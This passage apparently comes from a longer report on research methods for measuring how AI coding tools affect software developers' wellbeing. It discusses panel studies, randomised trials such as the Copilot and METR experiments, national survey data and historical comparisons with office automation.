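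The tools change even faster than people's standards. Between October and April, 82% of the people in Vella and Blincoe's panel changed their combination of AI tools, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Ratings could differ in April because of newer tools, more practice or both. Researchers can't stop developers from changing tools for a year, but they can record the date of each change. If one team gets a new agent in March and another gets it in June, researchers can compare the two teams in April.

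### A schedule for one year

The schedule below would suit a panel of about 330 developers, including some who don't use AI. It should start before a company introduces agents or makes another large change to its tools.

| When | What participants do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start, month 6 and month 12 | Complete the 39-item question set and rate the fictional developer's day | Measures lasting change and shifting standards |
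| One working week at each of those times | Spend two minutes every evening recording tasks, AI use, exhaustion and whether the work felt worthwhile | Reduces random error and separates good days from bad ones |
| Every other month of the year | Answer three questions, on exhaustion, satisfaction and any change of job or tools | Dates the changes and keeps people in touch with the study |
| Within two weeks of a change of tools | Keep the evening diary for another week | Captures the change while it is recent |
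| After dropping out | Answer one question by telephone, if among a random sample of those who left | Shows whether unhappy people left more often |

Apart from the extra diary weeks, this takes each person a little over an hour over the year. The last questionnaire falls in the same season as the first, which matters for someone like Ruth, whose workload peaks every spring. A six-month panel would compare her busiest month with one of her quietest.

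A random quarter of participants should skip the diaries. If their questionnaire answers change in the same way as everyone else's, keeping a diary probably did not alter the results. The researcher should keep the questionnaire's original wording throughout, even if it begins to look dated, and put questions about new tools at the end.

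## Running experiments when almost everyone already uses AI

A panel study can show that a developer grew more exhausted after her team got an AI agent, but her employer may have tightened deadlines in the same month. If the employer had chosen at random which teams got the agent, tight deadlines would be about equally common among teams with and without it, as would bad managers, long commutes, gloomy temperaments and everything else nobody thought to measure. If exhaustion then differed between the two groups by more than chance could explain, the random assignment must have caused the difference.

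In an experiment, a difference in wellbeing between developers with and without an AI tool usually means the tool caused it, but not always. Developers know whether they have the tool, unlike patients in a drug trial who can't tell a pill from a placebo. Those who wanted the tool and didn't get it may be disappointed, which makes the tool look better than it is.

Random assignment supports only comparisons between the assigned groups. Papers about randomised trials often report other results, such as how one group's answers changed over time, and these have the same weaknesses as any before-and-after survey.

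### Three weeks with GitHub Copilot

For *Dear Diary* (2024), Butler, Suh and colleagues ran a trial in the summer of 2023, when they could still easily find developers who had never used an AI assistant. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at a large software company. They randomly assigned those new to AI assistants to two groups, giving one GitHub Copilot for three weeks and asking the other to avoid generative AI. Engineers who already used Copilot formed a third group. Everyone answered a questionnaire at the start and end and kept a short daily diary. The final analysis covered 106 people: 35 newcomers with Copilot, 29 newcomers without it and 42 existing users.

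| Result | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 | Newcomers with Copilot, before and after |
| Agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 | Newcomers with Copilot, before and after |
| Trust in the tools and feelings at work did not change significantly | Answers before and after |
| Coding time, pull requests and other logged activity showed no significant effect | The two randomised groups |
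| 66% reported a change in how they felt about their work | None (written answers at the end) |

The only formal test between the randomised groups used the activity logs and detected no difference. The increases in liking and usefulness are large, and using Copilot probably caused much of them, but the paper doesn't test whether they were larger than the changes among people without Copilot.

Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 among newcomers with Copilot and from 4.23 to 4.46 among those without it. If only the first group had been surveyed, the rise might have looked like a sign that the tool had made them more confident. Butler and colleagues suggest that the constant AI news that summer had made developers surer of what they could do that AI could not.

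The 66% is the least reliable figure. It comes from 88 written answers to a question about how AI tools had affected people's feelings about their work and workplace. The final sample had only 77 Copilot users, so some answers must have come from people outside it. The paper also reports that 38% of the answers described no change, which leaves 62%, not 66%. Not all the changes were good, either. The most common was greater satisfaction, followed by less boredom, but some people feared that companies would soon need fewer engineers.

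The unchanged ratings of feelings at work are weak evidence too. At the start, people already rated both their energy and their fulfilment at about 4 out of 5, so there was little room for improvement. Groups of 35 and 29 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/35 + 1/29) = 0.70

standard deviations, and a realistic effect of a coding assistant on job satisfaction is probably much smaller.

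A quarter of the people asked to avoid AI tried it anyway, and a quarter of those given Copilot never used it. The researchers excluded both groups from the final comparison. This partly undoes the random assignment, because people who ignored Copilot may have been the busiest or the most sceptical. After the exclusions, women made up 29% of the newcomers with Copilot and 10% of those without, even though the researchers had designed the assignment to balance gender. They could have kept everyone in their assigned group and corrected for incomplete use afterwards.

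### Enjoyment with AI and boredom without it

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang compared feelings between randomised groups, although their participants were writing documents, not software. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and data analysts, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

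People with access to ChatGPT enjoyed the tasks 0.5 standard deviations more than people without it. They also finished 11 minutes sooner than those without it, who took 27 minutes on average, so part of the enjoyment could have been relief at finishing early. A fifth of participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, whether or not they had ChatGPT. Comparing enjoyment with and without ChatGPT among just those participants would show how much of the effect was due to saved time.

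The effects on feelings had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. Noy and Zhang interpret them as reactions to a first encounter with the technology. But the follow-up surveys couldn't test whether regular users still enjoyed their work more, because the groups no longer differed much in their use of ChatGPT. After two weeks, 34% of the group that had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the other group. Even if regular use raised enjoyment by 0.5 standard deviations, a 16-point gap in use would produce a difference of 0.08 between the groups, and the smallest difference a survey of that size could reliably detect is about 0.27.

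Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people go back to working without AI. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that they ran four experiments with 3,500 participants, who wrote things like emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked unaided on the second, while others did both unaided. People who had just used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, the desire to do a task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of what they had produced with AI and so less connected to the work. The second task may also have seemed slow by comparison.

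If the same thing happens to developers, it will distort experiments in which each person does some tasks with AI and some without. Suppose developers enjoy tasks equally with and without AI, at 3.5 out of 5, but rate an unaided task only 3.1 when it follows one done with AI. If half of the unaided tasks come straight after AI tasks, their average falls to 3.3. AI will then appear to raise enjoyment by 0.2 points, when it has only lowered enjoyment of the unaided tasks that follow. Researchers can check for this by comparing ratings of unaided tasks that follow AI tasks with ratings of unaided tasks that don't.

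### A workplace result that MIT disavowed

These experiments lasted between an hour and three weeks. In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to offer much better evidence, from the introduction of AI at a real company. As The Decoder reports, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a company with more than 1,000 researchers, where teams with AI discovered 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed that AI had made the researchers less satisfied, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper.

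Then a computer scientist from outside MIT raised concerns. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that a confidential review had concluded the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. The university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor withdrew their support.

The claim about satisfaction was easy to believe because it matched a common worry that AI takes the creative part of a job and leaves people with the checking. But praise from famous economists and press coverage showed only that the paper was interesting. Readers should have asked whether anyone except the author could confirm that the data existed. Confirmation could have come from a co-author who had handled the files, a contact at the company, or an independent researcher who had inspected the records in confidence. An ethics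 approval and an analysis plan registered before the rollout would also have given readers something to check. To judge the satisfaction result, readers needed to know whether scientists had answered the same questions before they got the tool, and whether colleagues still waiting for it had also answered them.

A surprising result from a single author and an unnamed company deserves little weight until someone independent has seen the data. The missing name doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since companies often have good reasons to stay anonymous. This result now deserves no weight, and neither it nor its collapse is evidence about whether AI makes scientists unhappy.

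### Feeling faster than the clock

The best-known experiment with professional developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), measured time rather than feelings, but it is still relevant to wellbeing. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

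The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. It lengthened them by 19%, but afterwards the developers still estimated that it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered whether the developers had accepted working more slowly because AI made the work easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which most had used during it. One said tasks felt like less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference. If AI did make the work easier, the developers may have mistaken ease for speed, and a company that looked only at completion times would have taken away a tool that improved their working day.

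The trial can't settle this because the developers didn't rate their enjoyment or effort after each task, which would have taken a few seconds. With 136 tasks in one condition and 110 in the other, such ratings could have revealed a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between the conditions.

### Developers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they completed more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both estimates were compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%.

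METR (2026) regards these results as unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part. They didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

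Selection would bias an experiment on enjoyment even more than one on speed. The developers who most dislike working without AI would decline to take part, and the rest would hold back the tasks they most dreaded doing without it, so the results would probably understate how much more developers enjoy working with AI.

Working without AI also means something different now than it did in 2021, when it was normal. A developer who has used agents for a year and must give them up for a week is losing a habit and may be out of practice. If that week is miserable, the experiment has measured how it feels to lose AI, so it can't show whether the job was better before AI arrived.

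METR suggests running shorter experiments with higher pay, which should persuade more people to follow the rules, or giving everyone the same tasks, which would stop them from holding any back. Either design would suit a study of enjoyment or mental effort, but not one of burnout, which takes months to develop, or of pride in a system that a developer has looked after for years. METR also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, but expects that even more of them would refuse.

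Evidence since then has come mostly from questionnaires and from students. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, a post by VibecodedThis, shows a METR chart in which technical workers estimate that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable in early 2026. These are perceived changes, like those that proved so inaccurate in the first trial. The post wrongly states that METR's second trial never took place. In November 2026, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* pointed out that experiments comparing programming with and without AI still covered few tasks and outcomes. For example, one by Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 69 participants, mostly students, and measured their time, the completeness of their work and whether they could answer questions about their code.

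### Giving both groups AI

Researchers can avoid refusals by giving everyone some form of AI and randomising which form they get. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 54 computing students, who built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers gave the second group a chatbot rather than no AI partly because people told to avoid AI often use it anyway.

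Students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate games, but their understanding of their own code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They recognised this and still preferred the agent. One of them wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Even students in the chatbot group preferred an agent for new tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

That may appeal to a student who gets course credit and will never see the game again. Ruth is responsible for other people's wages, so an agent that left her unsure how the payroll code worked could make her anxious. People can also prefer a tool without feeling enjoyment or pride. Repeating the experiment with developers who have to maintain the code afterwards would show whether they share the preference.

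Another student study, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), measured ownership directly. In it, 29 students programmed with ChatGPT and 26 with Google but no AI. The ChatGPT group considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the Google group, and 38% of the ChatGPT group would have named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author. DORA's 2025 survey put the probability that AI reduces developers' sense of ownership at only 21%. The two results may not conflict, because the students were judging code that was about an hour old, whereas professionals come to know their code by repairing and extending it, whoever wrote the first version.

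Researchers can also randomize how decisions are divided between the person and the AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write one short story without AI and another with ChatGPT. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student one of three ways of working. One group let the AI do everything and only approved or rejected the results. Another came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to the AI. The last group worked with the AI throughout.

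Students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied than the other two groups. One of them felt "super removed from the content of the story". In their essays about the experience, they also expressed less pride (p = 0.005), though this result narrowly misses significance after correcting for the ten themes tested. The evidence is only suggestive, because the groups' satisfaction ratings differed on the second day but the changes since the first day did not differ significantly.

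It does fit the idea that people feel a result is theirs when they made the decisions behind it, as Marek did and Ruth did not. To test this, researchers could have half of a group of developers write the plan for each feature and the other half approve a plan written by the agent, then ask both halves a month later how proud they are of the result.

### What else a company can randomise

Pressure to use AI may affect developers' wellbeing more than the tools do. A company that scores everyone on their use of AI, much as SoftHouse did with its maturity model, could test this by dropping the scores for randomly chosen teams for three months, which would take away nothing developers want. If those teams used agents just as much as teams that were still scored, but felt better, the scoring had been lowering their wellbeing. Adding pressure to randomly chosen teams would answer the same question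 but would be hard to justify to an ethics committee.

To test whether choosing which tasks to give to an agent affects developers' satisfaction, researchers can pair developers who do similar work. One member of each pair, picked at random, chooses the tasks, and the other has to hand over the same kinds of task. Both then have the same mix of work, so any difference in satisfaction comes from having the choice. Without the pairing, the developers with a choice would probably hand over different tasks, and researchers couldn't tell whether the choice or the tasks made them happier.

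Training is the easiest thing to randomise, because a company can rarely train everybody at once. The developers who are waiting should get an unrelated course of the same length, because a day away from code review might itself improve their mood. Noy and Zhang similarly gave their comparison group a parallel task, signing up for a document editor.

A company can use these experiments to choose whichever of its options is better for its staff, but none of them can show whether developers would be happier if generative AI had never existed.

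### Teams and sample size

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 392 developers in each group, as in a panel, but only if each person's answers are independent of everyone else's. If researchers give agents to half of the developers on a team, the other half will have to review the agents' code, so the agents affect both halves. Assigning whole teams is usually better.

But people on the same team have the same manager and deadlines, so their answers are somewhat alike, and each extra teammate adds less information than a stranger would. The required number rises by a factor of

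1 + (team size − 1) × (correlation within teams)

With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. Each group then needs 392 × 1.35, or about 530 people, which is 67 teams. A study that randomly assigned one large department to each group would have thousands of answers but only one unit per group, and a popular head of department could explain the whole result.

Measuring wellbeing before the experiment as well as after reduces the number of developers needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variance in the second, and the required sample falls from 392 independent developers to about 251.

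### Staggered rollouts

When a company plans to give everyone a new agent, a lottery can decide which teams get it first. Suppose half of the teams start in March and the rest in June. Everyone answers a questionnaire in February, and the researcher compares the two halves in April and May. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, and a lottery is arguably the fairest way to set the order.

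The comparison ends in June, when the waiting teams get the agent. After that, the researcher can compare three months of use with none only by using data from before then, and cannot measure the effect of a full year of use. The waiting teams may also borrow accounts or postpone dull work until they get the agent, so the researcher should check the logs for agent use and backlogs in those teams.

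Comparing teams that are just starting with the agent to teams that already have it can give badly wrong results. Suppose the agent raises exhaustion by 0.1 points for every month of use. From the start of May to the start of July, exhaustion rises by 0.2 points in teams that started in March and by 0.1 in teams that started at the start of June. Subtracting the March teams' rise from the June teams' rise gives -0.1, so the agent appears to lower exhaustion although it raised it in every team. Researchers should compare new users only with teams that are still waiting for the agent.

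### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

Companies that won't randomize who may use a tool may still agree to randomize who is encouraged to use it. A random half of the developers could get a personal demonstration of a new agent, help setting it up and a weekly reminder, while everyone else remains free to use it. A company could also encourage people to use AI less, by inviting a random half of its staff to write code by hand for the first hour of each day, as one engineer at SoftHouse chose to do.

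The researcher then compares everyone who was encouraged with everyone who was not, whatever they went on to do. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the original problem, since keen and cheerful people may be the first to try the agent. If 70% of the encouraged developers use it and 30% of the others do, encouragement has raised use by 40 percentage points. A difference in wellbeing of 0.08 standard deviations between the two groups then implies an effect of

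0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20

among the people whose behaviour the encouragement changed.

The same correction works in ordinary trials where some people ignore their assignment. In the Copilot trial, about 75% of one group and 25% of the other used AI. Because that gap is 50 points, Butler and colleagues could have kept everybody in the comparison and doubled the difference in outcomes between the groups. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the gap in use was at least 60 points, so the gain of 0.5 in enjoyment corresponds to at most about 0.8 for people who used ChatGPT because of the experiment.

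Dividing in this way assumes that encouragement affects wellbeing only by changing use. But a friendly demonstration might please people who never open the agent, and weekly reminders might annoy them. The group that isn't encouraged should therefore get equally friendly attention on an unrelated subject. The result also doesn't apply to enthusiasts who would have used the agent anyway, or to people who would refuse it regardless.

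The main drawback is the required sample size. Diluting an effect from 0.20 to 0.08 reduces it to 40% of its original size, so the experiment needs 6.25 times as many participants (1/0.40²).

| Design, for a true effect of 0.2 | Developers in each group |
|---|---|
| Assign individuals, and everyone complies | 392 |
| Assign teams of eight, and everyone complies | About 530 (67 teams) |
| Encourage individuals, raising use by 60 points | About 1,090 |
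| Encourage individuals, raising use by 40 points | 2,450 |
| Encourage teams of eight, raising use by 40 points | About 3,310 (414 teams) |

Few companies have 4,900 developers to divide between two groups, so most encouragement experiments on wellbeing would need several companies to take part. More effective encouragement reduces the number of developers needed. If an extra hour of personal help widened the gap in use between the groups from 40 to 60 points, the study would need fewer than half as many people. A pilot with a few dozen developers can show roughly how large the gap will be before anyone pays for the full experiment.

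## Using national surveys and employment records

Few companies could supply the thousands of developers that such experiments need, but statistics offices and research institutes regularly survey samples of that size. They don't sell AI tools or employ the respondents. Some have asked the same questions for decades, so they have measurements from before generative AI. In some countries, researchers can also link the answers to tax and employment records, which don't depend on respondents' memories.

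The drawback is that most of these surveys did not ask who used AI until recently. Researchers often infer it from people's occupations instead.

### Scoring an occupation's exposure

An exposure score estimates how much AI could affect an occupation. Statistics Denmark has applied one, the AI Occupational Exposure score, to Danish workers. This score reflects how closely AI applications relate to the human abilities an occupation requires, so a job that depends on reading and reasoning scores higher than one that depends on strength and balance. Other scores measure the share of an occupation's tasks on which AI could save a lot of time, so an occupation with 12 such tasks out of 20 scores 0.6.

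A score describes what AI could do, so Ruth gets the same score as a payroll developer who has never opened an AI tool. It also doesn't show whether AI helps people or replaces them. Scores go out of date too, because one based on chatbots leaves out tasks that only agents can carry out.

### Comparing changes in exposed and other jobs

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In this invented example, workers rate their job satisfaction from 0 to 10 before and after AI tools arrive.

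| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 7.2 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Other jobs | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |

The estimated effect is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. A survey taken only afterwards would have shown no difference between the groups, and one that followed only the exposed workers would have shown half the effect.

The method assumes that without AI, satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether satisfaction changed similarly in both groups in earlier years. If the two surveys were two years apart and exposed workers had already been losing 0.1 points a year relative to everyone else, the old trend would explain the whole −0.2. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but another event could still have affected one group between the surveys. For example, technology companies cut many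 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and the layoffs alone could have made developers less satisfied.

If only 40% of the exposed workers use AI, and nobody in the other jobs does, the effect per user appears to be

−0.2 / 0.40 = −0.5

This is correct only if AI has no effect on the 60% who don't use it. Colleagues' use breaks that condition, because a developer who refuses AI may still have to review code that an agent wrote. If this costs each non-user 0.1 points, the effect per user is

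(−0.2 − 0.60 × (−0.1)) / 0.40 = −0.35

Fear of job loss can violate the condition. If it lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points for everyone in an exposed job, whether or not they use AI, then it explains the whole drop and using AI has no effect. The figure of −0.2 would still describe AI's average effect on exposed workers, but dividing it by 0.40 would wrongly attribute the effect of that fear to using the tools.

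Fears of being replaced by technology spread beyond the people who use AI. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analysed a 2023 survey of Finnish employees and found that 15.5% of those who worked with AI saw a threat that technology would replace their work. Among people who didn't use AI but whose workplace did, the figure was 13.0%, compared with 5.4% in workplaces without AI. Part of that gap is probably because people in the two kinds of workplace do different jobs.

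### Satisfaction in the German household panel

Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella applied difference-in-differences to data from 2000 to 2020 in the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same people. They based each worker's exposure to AI on the first occupation recorded for that person, so that people who changed jobs to avoid AI, or to work with it, would not distort the comparison.

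Their 2023 discussion paper found that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives. It found no discernible effect on mental health, anxiety or depression, according to a summary from IZA, the labour economics institute that issued the paper. But the version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 found no significant harm to wellbeing when exposure was scored by occupation. It found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction only when workers reported their own exposure to AI.

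The answer therefore depended on how the researchers measured exposure. Workers' own reports are a better guide than occupational scores to whether they deal with AI, but dissatisfied people may be quicker to notice AI. The data end two years before ChatGPT's release, so the study is a good model for research on coding agents but contains no evidence about them.

### Robots, meaning and autonomy

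Workers can remain satisfied with their jobs while finding the work less meaningful. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) measured meaning directly, along with the three needs in self-determination theory. They matched workers' answers from the 2010, 2015 and 2021 European Working Conditions Surveys to the growth in industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries across 20 countries.

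Something like a national slump may affect both how many robots an industry buys and how its workers feel. To reduce this problem, Nikolova and colleagues predicted each industry's robot growth from growth in the same industry in the other countries. This removes influences specific to one country, but not those that affect an industry everywhere.

They estimate that doubling robotisation lowers meaningfulness by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. The estimates for competence and relatedness are also negative but less reliable. To show that these effects matter, they consider what would happen if the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, with 629. That would be an increase of about 750%, so they multiply 0.9% by 7.5 and get a 6.8% loss of meaningfulness.

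That multiplication exaggerates the loss. In their model, each doubling has roughly the same effect, and going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, so the loss would be under 3%. Meaningfulness scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so this is about 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.34.

People with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, but those who worked with computers, whom Nikolova and colleagues regard as controlling the machine, did not. The loss of meaning was much the same whatever people's tasks were. If AI agents have similar effects, keeping developers in charge of them might protect autonomy without preserving a sense of purpose.

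This is only a hypothesis, because the study excluded most service industries, where the majority of developers work. Nikolova and colleagues also didn't know whether a given respondent worked near a robot. In the 2021 survey the effect on autonomy became positive, perhaps because workers had adapted, or because 54% of that year's sample had a degree, up from about 30%.

### Asking people whether they use AI

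The Finnish survey asked people directly about their use of AI instead of relying on exposure scores. It had 5,742 respondents and a 71% response rate, far higher than in most developer surveys. Only 9% of respondents worked with AI themselves.

Those users rated their job satisfaction 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than people in workplaces without AI. After Bryson and colleagues adjusted for occupation, education, health and other characteristics, the gap shrank to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the raw gap came from AI being more common in jobs that people already liked. A sample of this kind could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 points (0.15 standard deviations) or more, so a smaller effect may exist.

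Work engagement, which covers enthusiasm, energy and happiness when absorbed in work, remained 0.12 standard deviations higher among users after the same adjustments. It was 0.36 standard deviations higher among people who called AI an essential part of their work, but this group had only 99 people. Employees who are already enthusiastic may also be more likely to take up AI.

### Danish surveys linked to employment records

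Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have much better data on developers in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to take a survey about AI chatbots. They linked 24,796 complete responses, 2,799 of them from people registered as software developers, to national records of earnings, hours and jobs.

The final data include only about 22% of the invited workers, so selection bias was a risk. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for it by randomly varying the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from about 20% to 23%, but reported use of AI hardly changed. This suggests that people who needed more persuading to respond didn't use AI very differently. The test provides little evidence about the large majority who didn't respond even when offered the largest prize.

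Chatbot users earned between 4% and 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupations. Employment records showed that users had the same advantage before ChatGPT existed, but researchers with only a one-time survey might have attributed it to chatbots. Difference-in-differences estimates of the effect on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero and ruled out average effects above 2%. The estimates for developers alone were less precise but also showed no significant effect.

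In the survey, 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This supports part of DORA's vacuum hypothesis, since other work did fill the time, but Humlum and Vestergaard did not ask whether people found that work valuable. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote AI, and for roughly 17% of those whose employers promoted it. Of the new tasks that involved AI, 35% consisted of reviewing its output or making sure that its use met ethical and legal standards, so supervisory work has reached other occupations too.

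Among people who had never used a chatbot at work, 4% reported new work because of AI. The share was 10% among teachers in this group, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Dividing by 0.40 in the invented example leaves out people like these.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may be taking the benefits of chatbots as easier or more engaging work instead of higher pay. If so, the effect should appear in wellbeing, which employment records don't measure. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to report a gain in job satisfaction, but this was a perceived change. Official records would probably also miss the prompts that Ranganathan and Ye saw people send over lunch and in the evening, so people may have worked more even though their recorded hours were stable. Humlum and Vestergaard's study ends in December 2024, before coding agents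 were in common use.

### Fear of losing a job

In Finland, 7.9% of employees saw a threat that technology would replace their work in 2018, and 7.8% did in 2023. The fear may have stayed the same, but Statistics Finland switched from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire between the two surveys, which may have affected how readily people admitted to worries. The 2023 survey was also too early to capture any reaction to AI agents.

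Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that at the end of 2025 the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. This is more worrying than the Finnish figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because a Finn who put the chance at 20% might well have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question about a threat.

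Both figures describe workers in general. *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* (Krzywdzinski, 2026) reports a large international survey of developers. Most respondents were cautiously optimistic about their prospects, but those whose work was already highly automated were significantly more worried about job security. Experience of automation had apparently not reassured them, although their worry may also reflect job cuts by employers that automate heavily.

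*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) found in March 2026 that the number of employed software developers had reached a record high after three years of AI use. In Denmark, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by the end of 2024. But across the 11 occupations studied, the share of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, so firms' adoption of chatbots explains little of the decline.

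Fear of being replaced can harm workers even if they keep their jobs, and a study that looked only at employment would miss that harm. Finns who feared replacement in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs over the next five years. Yet in the 2023 survey, people with that fear were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their workplace used AI.

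### The most useful question to add

Broad questions limit what these surveys can show about AI. The Finnish question covers chatbots, machine translation and machine vision together. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, based on more than 8,000 employees in 27 EU countries, links AI exposure weakly to lower life satisfaction and financial security. But its measure combines AI systems with software that allocates work and tracks employees, so it groups developers who direct agents with warehouse workers whose movements are timed, even though the two have little in common.

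*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses more recent data from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which other researchers can also obtain. If the survey's questions on meaningful work match the earlier ones, researchers could repeat Nikolova and colleagues' analysis with generative AI in place of robots.

The most useful addition would be a question about AI use in a panel that already measures job satisfaction every year, such as Germany's: "On how many of your last five working days did an AI tool carry out a whole task for you?" A follow-up should ask people who answer "none" whether their colleagues used such tools. Researchers could then compare each person's satisfaction before and after they started delegating to AI, without relying on an exposure score. They could also see whether satisfaction changed among non-users whose colleagues had started using AI.

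The panel would also need extra developers. If 3% of the Finnish sample were developers, it would contain about 172. If half of them used agents, researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.43 standard deviations between users and non-users. With the 2,799 developers in the Danish data, split the same way, they could detect differences as small as 0.11 standard deviations.

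## Comparing developers with earlier cases of automated office and professional work

Coding agents are too new for any survey to show how developers feel after ten years of using them. People in other occupations have worked for longer with tools that took over part of their jobs. Clerks moved to computers in the 1970s and 1980s, and translators and physicians have gone through similar changes since. Their experience can suggest what may happen to developers, but only if the comparison is fair.

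### Five rules for a fair comparison

People can cite translators to argue that AI will make developers miserable, or physicians, whom AI now spares a good deal of paperwork, to argue the opposite. These rules make it harder to cite only the case that supports one's argument.

1. Compare the same outcome, since a tool can make work both less tiring and less interesting.
2. Compare people who have had their tools for a similar time. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the enjoyment that came with ChatGPT had disappeared two weeks later.
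3. Find out who chose the tool. People who volunteer for a tool are likely to be happier with it than people whose client or manager imposes it.
4. Find out whether people liked the tasks it took over.
5. Find out whether anybody lost work, since job losses also affect the people who remain.

### The deskilling of programmers

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from the work itself, keeping the planning for a few people and giving the rest to workers they can pay less and replace easily. He thought this was happening in offices as well as factories, and that computers were contributing to it.

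Philip Kraft, a sociologist, extended the argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). Kraft's main example was structured programming, the practice of building a program from small, standard parts with few ways of jumping between them. Kraft argued that this let managers divide a program among many people, none of whom had to understand the whole, which made each person easier to replace.

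The later history of programming doesn't fit this account well. The number of programmers grew enormously, and they stayed well paid. Structured programming also came largely from computer scientists such as Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted fewer errors, and many programmers were glad to have code they could follow. Research on other offices from the 1980s found that the harm computers did depended on the level of the job.

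Braverman's supporters and critics could still both be right, because a job and an occupation can change in opposite directions. Suppose an insurance office has 60 clerks whose work rates 4 out of 10 for skill and 40 analysts whose work rates 8. The average is 5.6. Computers then simplify the clerks' work to a 3, but the office now needs only 30 clerks and employs 70 analysts. The average rises to

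(0.30 × 3) + (0.70 × 8) = 6.5

although every remaining clerk has a duller job than before. Average skill among developers could likewise rise while some of them do simpler work.

Employment records are one way to test Kraft's argument today. If companies were using AI to make developers cheaper, developers' pay should be falling, but the Danish records showed no significant effect on their earnings by the end of 2024. Coding agents were not yet in common use then, so the test is worth repeating.

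### Clerks and mill operators

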